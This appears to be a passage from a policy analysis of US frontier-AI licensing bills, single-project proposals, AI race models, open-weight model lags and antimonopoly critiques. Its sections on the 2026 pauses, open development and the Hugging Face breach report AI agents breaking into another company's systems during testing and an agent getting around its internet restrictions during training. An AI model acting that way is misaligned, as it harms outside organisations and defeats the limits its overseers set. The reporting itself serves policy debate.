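Even if courts treat a release as speech, whether a licensing law survives could depend on its procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. The Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and to prove their case there. It later held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permits unrelated to content need not follow that procedure, but do need clear standards that limit officials'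 discretion. An AI license with a short deadline, a narrow list of dangers and quick court review would be more likely to survive than one that officials could refuse for any reason they thought serious. Amodei's limit of four areas of risk would help, but the phrase "unacceptably dangerous" would need to be defined in detail.

Informal pressure has less legal protection than a well-drafted license. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech they dislike. A developer that held back a model after an unofficial warning could rely on that decision, but it would have to show that officials coerced it to suppress speech they disliked. Persuasion or ordinary safety regulation would not be enough.

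Opponents can also object that Congress would be delegating too much power to an agency. This objection applies most to the SAFE AI Act, under which officials could limit the growth of an entire industry's capabilities. The Supreme Court allows such delegation if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle," and it has interpreted that requirement loosely. In 1943 it upheld a law under which officials granted radio licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity," and in 2025 it reaffirmed the lenient test in a case about telephone subsidies. The radio case is an imperfect precedent for AI, because the Court relied on the shortage of frequencies when it rejected the broadcasters' free speech argument, and AI models don't interfere with one another.

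Each of Jayapal's charters, such as one for OpenAI or Anthropic, would have to be an act of Congress, which the president could veto. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a decision by Congress that changes someone's legal rights has to pass both houses and go to the president. A charter would come up for renewal after ten years, and the company might lose its right to operate simply because Congress was too busy to renew it.

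### Where Congress stands

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their majorities begin in January, when all bills the old Congress has not passed expire. Schiff will have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act, a month after first introducing it. Lieu wants his Kill Switch Act to pass before January.

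AP reports that Congress has not settled what to include in final AI legislation, whether federal law should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a select panel because it could take over part of their work. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it includes continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release to confirm that developers meet federal safeguards.

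Positions on whether federal law should override state AI laws have changed quickly. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. For example, if federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the July bill would have blocked a new state rule requiring a report within three days, but the revised outline would let that rule stand. Developers might therefore need other approvals besides the federal one.

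Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, the main rules would begin in January 2029. By then, developers would be using about eight times as much computing for frontier models as on the day he signed, if that computing kept growing 4.1-fold a year.

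Trump has given little sign that he would sign such a law. In September he dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax." Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives with full attendance. At least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. The three Commerce Department bills currently have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

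## The case for a single project

The licensing bills in Congress would let companies keep competing, and people who want a single project see that competition as part of the danger. A company that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. A license would penalize companies that give in to that pressure but wouldn't remove it. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could spend the extra months on safety.

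Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favors giving one project at least a short-term monopoly, because AI systems may eventually speed up their own development. Being able to pause for even a few months at that point could be very valuable.

Competition can also keep companies developing AI when all of them would rather stop. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount this in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and may take it further even if each sees immediately when the other stops. If they find out only after a long delay,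 both may continue until disaster strikes.

One project would also be simpler to supervise. If a model from one of four licensees helped someone build a weapon, that company could say that the other three models would have given the same help, an excuse a single project would not have. But a single chain of command needs outside oversight. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that the American government hid much of the money for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress by putting it in a secret account.

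### Two designs

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks allies and private investors would prevent that kind of secrecy, because they would not put money into a project they knew nothing about. He describes a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States, with members such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. Licensed companies in each country could then adapt the model and sell access to it. If this pilot worked, the partners would build a bigger cluster every year or two.

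Private companies would not be banned, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. A company could either join or work with older chips. Belfield expects the market to go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one." The American government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they disagreed.

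Belfield ranks an allied project against a purely American one and against private companies on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse, second to the American project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, and the private companies in his ranking are not under strict licensing. One reason he ranks them last on safety is that they don't pay for the risks they impose on others, which a license is supposed to correct. His paper also describes government approval of private training runs as an earlier step on the same path.

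The Forethought plan is modeled on Intelsat, the organization that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

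Companies could buy shares but not vote, which might weaken the checks on the United States. The draft treaty gives 52% of the shares to the United States and 15% to the other founders, reserves 10% for countries that follow the rules, and leaves 23% for other investors. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold slightly more than two-thirds of the voting shares (52 of 77). The only remaining check would be a requirement that the other founders agree, which is in the summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

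The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and each founder would have access to kill switches in the data centers and hold part of the encrypted model weights. Members would also forbid anyone to train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. That is a training license, with a threshold ten times the one in the FRONTIER Act. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

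### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

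A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The cost is therefore ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

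s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Each added team leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but makes it less likely that any given team will win and have to live with its own shortcuts. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to give up any safety.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues analyze give these chances of disaster:

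| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a smaller lead means more risk. Adding teams almost always increases the risk too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 10, for example, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

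*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about information from the 2013 model, in which each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In the newer model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Firms that can hide new capabilities for a while find it harder to hold back together, because one could build a large lead before the other noticed. Licensed companies would deal with one another for years, which is closer to the newer model, and inspectors who reported capabilities quickly would probably help them hold back.

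Falling behind may lead developers to neglect safety even when they haven't calculated that doing so would help them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. A regulator with limited staff might therefore watch the licensee furthest behind most closely.

### Rules on safety and rules on speed

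The 2013 model assumes that every team chooses its own safety level. An enforced license would remove that choice. If the law required s to be at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, whether there were two teams or five. A license could also reduce enmity by requiring the winner to sell its rivals access to its models, which would make losing less harmful to them. With four teams that know nothing about capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the table from 50% to zero.

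A real regulator cannot observe s, though. It can check that a company ran a test and fixed what the test found, but nobody can measure the chance that a new model will cause a disaster. Companies could meet every requirement and still cut corners on anything the rules didn't cover.

Licensed developers could also keep racing each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that divide their computing among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In his model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule sets the research share for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan takes the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by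 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he assumes 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

In Gan's model, a rule that covers only safety work does much less to prevent catastrophe. If every lab has to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs take computing away from customers and also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026 has no speed limit, so in the model it does not slow the labs at all.

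Gan's formula also allows a direct comparison with a single project. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With his numbers this comes to 8.3% a month for three labs. For one lab the second term disappears and the hurdle is just r, or 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. In this model a single project is therefore no safer than three licensees under a perfectly enforced speed limit, as long as the total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs there are. The SAFE AI Act draft would let officials set such a limit. The MONITOR Act covers only releases.

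### One project compared with several

Hadshar and Davidson compare the two arrangements more broadly in a Forethought note. They agree that a single project would reduce racing among western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also compete and regulation could limit racing between separate companies.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling western computing could speed up American development and lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to slow down when AI systems become most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A very large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had created the project to beat China could find it politically difficult to pause, even with a large lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an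 AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, so a western project would still have rivals abroad, though few of them could afford frontier training.

Concentration of power tips Hadshar and Davidson against centralizing. Designers could add checks and balances to a single project, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring those checks.

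They still call the question very unclear. The answer depends on how much China would speed up, which nobody can estimate well, and on how much extra risk of dictatorship one would accept to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend at below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of their reasoning and still prefer a single project. They would also reconsider if regulation could not restrain western companies, or if a government could protect one project from theft but not several. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

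### Protecting several companies from theft

An attacker who wants frontier model weights has to succeed only once. The leading models are close in capability, so stealing from any leading developer would yield nearly the best one. Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, compared with 10% for a single project that is as secure as each company.

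But a single project would be a more attractive target. If attackers concentrated on it and raised its risk of theft above 34%, merging the companies would make theft more likely. The project might also employ as many people in as many buildings as the four companies together. The Manhattan Project was a single, heavily guarded project, but Klaus Fuchs and several others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

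On RAND's scale of five security levels, Belfield writes, no company in 2024 had reached level 3, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Only levels 4 and 5 protect against a determined state. At those levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, ask permission to travel abroad and answer questions about their finances and drug use. Such rules would make hiring harder and slow research, so Belfield expects companies to adopt them only if the government requires the same of their competitors and helps them all.

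That argument supports licensing as much as a single project, since every license could carry the same security conditions. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't secure several projects, though they add that they aren't security experts. Whether it could probably depends on what is in short supply. If companies lack the incentive to spend money on security, a license can provide it. If the country has too few people who can defend a data center against a foreign intelligence service, each additional licensee gets a weaker team. Officials could test this by having the same government specialists try to break into every company. If two companies could keep them out but four could not, that would be a strong reason to issue fewer licenses.

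### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the two leading companies each stopped some of their work, though no law required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Three days later Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

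OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. OpenAI set no end date. Reuters reported that it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it must have lifted at least part of the pause within about two months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei reported on 30 November, was in addition to its summer pause.

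Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI visibly lost its position. They held the first two places in September and again in November, though on different indexes. Google moved up to third, but 9to5Google reported Google's first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, only days after OpenAI's broader pause began, so most of the work on it must have been done before that pause.

This is weak evidence that a company can safely slow down alone. The frontier usually gains about half a point on Epoch's index in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six. Differences that small are hard to see between companies that release models at different times. The two summer pauses also came close together, and each covered only part of the company's work. In Gan's model, one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing and the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing. Together, these cuts achieve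 only 27% of what a common rule would.

The summer pauses also came just after both companies had to explain why their models had broken into other organizations' computers, and pausing may have been the easiest way to reassure customers and officials. A company that has had no such security failure has less to gain by pausing.

An enforced rule would be a better test, especially if inspectors recorded how the companies used their computing before and after the rule took effect. If a new safety requirement led them to shift computing from customers to capability research, as Gan's labs do, the race would be continuing in a form the rule didn't cover. Testing times would also help show how much pressure the companies were under. Companies under strong pressure would do the required minimum and release the next day, while those under less pressure would sometimes test for longer, even with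 a rival close behind.

The most useful test of licensing would be an order that stopped one licensee while the others continued. If the others kept to their testing schedules, enforced rules would have achieved much of what people want from a single project. If they rushed out new models to win the stopped company's customers, licensing would not have ended the race.

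## The case for open development

Supporters of open development think licensing would fail to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and that if it succeeded, those few would have too much power over everyone else. Two essays from 2023 set out most of this case.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in reply to the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He compares a large model to a computer or a pen and argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A company that has to prove its model safe can therefore only keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service. Its own staff still have the full model and can retrain it for new tasks, study its weights and use it to build a better one.

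Howard expects that if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will go after the full models. Some would train their own, some would steal the weights, and some would seek jobs at the AI companies or on the licensing board. He warns that the winners could become more powerful than any state. He would rather let everyone have the full models, because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect, and outside experts could help look for dangers. Regulators would control risky uses rather than access to the models, for example by requiring safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

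Later events have weakened part of this argument. Howard reasoned that developing a model can't hurt anyone, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it. Developers now let models act on computers during training and testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so a rule about customers' uses would not have covered them. Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen from 126 to more than 162.

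In the other essay, AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a malicious developer would not apply for a license, so officials would have to monitor data centers to find unlicensed training. As training got cheaper, they would have to monitor more and more of them. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, took 60 days on 384 graphics chips. At the cloud prices that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and bulk buyers pay less.

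Narayanan and Kapoor also list harms of having a few companies supply everyone's AI. A security flaw in one model would expose every application that uses it, and employers using the same model would tend to reject the same people. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten, but if they all use one model, half are. If they are split among four independent models, the share is one in sixteen, so four licensees would be much better than one project but still much worse than open development.

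Both essays also warn about speech. The company that runs the most widely used chatbot decides what it will discuss, and the chatbot's answers could shift opinions on a large scale. How much a license would add to this problem depends on whether it exempts older models. If it does, people who dislike the leading companies' limits can run an open model that is several months behind. But the best of these models are now Chinese, and Lawfare lists censorship among the worries about them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems in the United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

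Large companies now make a commercial case for open development. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned Washington against broad restrictions on open models. Their letter, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, compares open weights to open-source software, which gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation to build on. Some of the signers would profit from open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out those chips.

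### Cheaper capabilities and a costlier frontier

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing might gain "a few years" at most. They cited a finding that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a company could repeat a $1 billion training run for about $67 million five years later. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They accept export controls on chips as a modest measure but want governments to prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks.

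Frontier models have become more expensive to train, though. Howard put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million, which he thought thousands of companies could afford. If the cost nearly triples every year, as in the earlier estimate, a frontier training run three years later would cost about $2.4 billion. Few companies can pay that, with or without a license. The falling-cost argument therefore holds for any fixed level of capability but not for the frontier. A license could help keep the newest capabilities in a few companies for a time, but those companies would have to keep developing new capabilities to stay ahead.

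Licensing thresholds based on computing would also miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as many and scored slightly lower, although it came out just half a year earlier. The Grok figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Kimi K2.5's training took about a seventeenth of the operations needed to reach the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Even GPT-5 fell below that threshold, according to another speculative estimate.

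### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, by finding the most recent date when the best closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

This method favors open models. Every score has a margin of error, and Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of simulated recalculations of the scores. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private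 tests. Part of that difference may come from outside companies that host open models and run them badly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the hacking skills of AI models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

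Long attacks require a model to follow a plan through many steps as well as know how to hack, and AISI can't tell which ability fell short. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and the networks have no active defenders. According to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index in October.

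| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many subjects | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The two four-month figures agree partly by coincidence. Epoch AI's general index averages a series of models over many subjects and resolves uncertainty in favor of open models. AISI's figure comes from one model in one field, at the time of that model's release.

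All these figures measure how old a closed model is when an open one matches it. A government would rather know when open models will match today's best, which can take longer after a sudden advance. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already had 60. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skills in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. When the two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US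 models by a wide margin*.

### Foreign developers and published weights

An American license could stop an American company from training or releasing a model, but it couldn't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing one in China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how much more control officials have over a hosted model than over published weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

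The government could instead limit how American companies use foreign models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, describes a plan to make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on Kimi. Officials had not restricted the Chinese developers at the time. Such rules might make American businesses less dependent on Chinese AI, but they wouldn't keep the models from criminals.

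Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, more capable one, a process called distillation. A license that depends on the size of a training run would miss the smaller model, even if the larger one came from a licensed company. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused distillers of sending Claude large volumes of requests to extract its reasoning. In October the company stopped users from editing conversation history and strengthened the separation between its models.

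A license could require such defenses. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. If American models refuse to write exploits, distillers have little to copy. A rule that kept the most dangerous capabilities out of public services might therefore also slow foreign developers, but only those that rely on distillation.

### Chips and clouds

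Foreign developers still need chips, and a few companies make the best ones. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that export controls on chips, advanced memory and networking equipment delay and degrade China's frontier training. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released competitive open-weight models by using more efficient methods. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that controls may buy time but probably can't decide who leads in AI when developers worldwide adapt open models. These views are compatible, because chip controls can lengthen the lag by making training harder but don't affect weights that are already public.

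Howard thought limits on computing were unenforceable because volunteers could link their home computers and train a model together. That may work for smaller models, but every company on late-2026 lists of leading models has its own large computing budget. To keep up, the volunteers would have to roughly quadruple their number of machines each year.

Cloud companies are another point of control. They can check who their customers are and report unusually large training runs. They could also watch for abuse of open models, since many people who download a large model will rent the machines to run it. ICLE's *You Can't Export Control the Future* emphasizes cloud services, identity checks and monitoring more than denying chips to rivals. Criminals with their own machines could avoid these checks, as could anyone who rented from a provider in a country that didn't require them.

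### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need models without restrictions, and their best example is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's computers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

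Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

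Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, so an open Chinese model had helped respond to an incident caused by closed American ones. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." The closed companies could have solved the problem with the filters by giving verified security teams unfiltered access. But to keep the data in-house, defenders need a model they can run themselves.

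GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was also four to seven months behind the frontier. This is a stronger argument for keeping capable open models legal than for publishing the newest ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who thinks supporters overstate the benefit, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

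### What a head start buys

Supporters of licensing can accept most of this. They need to control a capability only while it is new and society is still preparing for it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers release models more openly as they demonstrate their safety. AISI also treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

Suppose defenders need P months to prepare for a new capability, and an open model has it after a lag of L months. The defenders are then exposed for P − L months, or not at all if L is larger than P. A four-month lag is enough for a software company that needs one month to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit. For a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment, the same lag cuts exposure from 24 months to 20.

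A head start is most useful when it shows defenders that they have to change how they work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. With several months' access to a closed model that could do the same, a browser maker could learn to shorten that delay before criminals had the tool, though it couldn't fix every future flaw in that time.

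A license can also waste part of the head start that defenders have before open developers catch up. Suppose a twelve-week review like the one in the earlier MONITOR Act example begins when training ends, and open developers would normally catch up four months after training ends. If they work independently, they will catch up only about five weeks after the closed model's release. If they depend on distilling released models, the review delays them too, and they will catch up nearly seven months after training ends. Defenders who get access at the start of the review have the full four or seven months, while those who must wait for the release lose twelve weeks in either case.

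Once the lag has passed and a foreign open model offers the same capability, American restrictions on it do little except hold back American developers. A regulator could then stop applying the requirement to software skills that defenders have learned to handle. If the capability is help with a biological weapon that has no vaccine, a delay of a few months would not be enough, and the American government would need the foreign developer, or that developer's government, to agree not to publish the weights.

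## The antimonopoly case against licensing

Antimonopoly critics, like supporters of open development, fear that licensing could give a few companies lasting power over everyone else. But some of these critics doubt that open models would prevent this. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that open models still run on chips and clouds that a few companies control, and that a dominant company can use open software to its own advantage. Google gives away the core of Android, for example, yet Apple is still its only real competitor in phone operating systems.

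Narechania and Sitaraman don't argue against licensing developers. They worry that in an unregulated market, a company with both a cloud and its own AI products can copy the products of rivals that rent its computers, overcharge those rivals, or give its own products better service. Investors then avoid start-ups that such a company could crush. Customers suffer too, because a company that dominates software for diagnosing cancer, for example, has little reason to make it more accurate. Narechania and Sitaraman would regulate early, because an industry that officials leave alone for years may become strong enough to block any rules.

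Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, rejects licenses in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), calling a license an act of exclusion. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. Officials once expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licenses, but the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed, while license holders kept their protection from competitors. In the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse."

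Critics on the right want less regulation. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he calls the two companies a duopoly and rejects both a cartel and a federal approval process. Townhall's own commentary calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March a White House economic official counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and saw no problem with concentration. To the extent that Sacks is right about the duopoly, the country can rely less on competition to discipline the two companies.

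### Who gains from the rules

Critics on both sides ask why companies would invite regulation. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an October 2026 essay in The American Conservative, gives one answer. Frontier developers spend huge sums on training because they fear a rival will overtake them, so a common slowdown would let all of them spend less.

The invented market from the earlier entry example has $60 billion a year in operating profit. Three equal companies get $20 billion each, so if staying at the frontier costs $25 billion a year, each loses $5 billion. If a slowdown cuts that cost to $15 billion, each makes $5 billion. But the slowdown also makes entry cheaper, and a fourth company, which would bring each share down to $15 billion, could just cover its costs. If license conditions add $2 billion a year to each company's costs, the fourth company stays out and the other three make $3 billion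 each.

The three companies therefore gain most from a slowdown combined with a costly license. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to a similar combination. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Similarly, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, doesn't want a small group of companies with similar commercial interests to write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

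The burden of compliance on newcomers is hard to estimate. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that a ten-person start-up could not meet rules written for a company of Anthropic's size, but he gives no figures. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, or $200 million a year. A company with $40 billion in sales would spend half a percent of its revenue on such a contract. A newcomer that had just met the "large developer" threshold in the July FRONTIER Act might spend $333 million a year on AI, and the same contract would add 60% to that budget. The newcomer would probably need less testing than Anthropic, but the cost would still take a larger share of its money.

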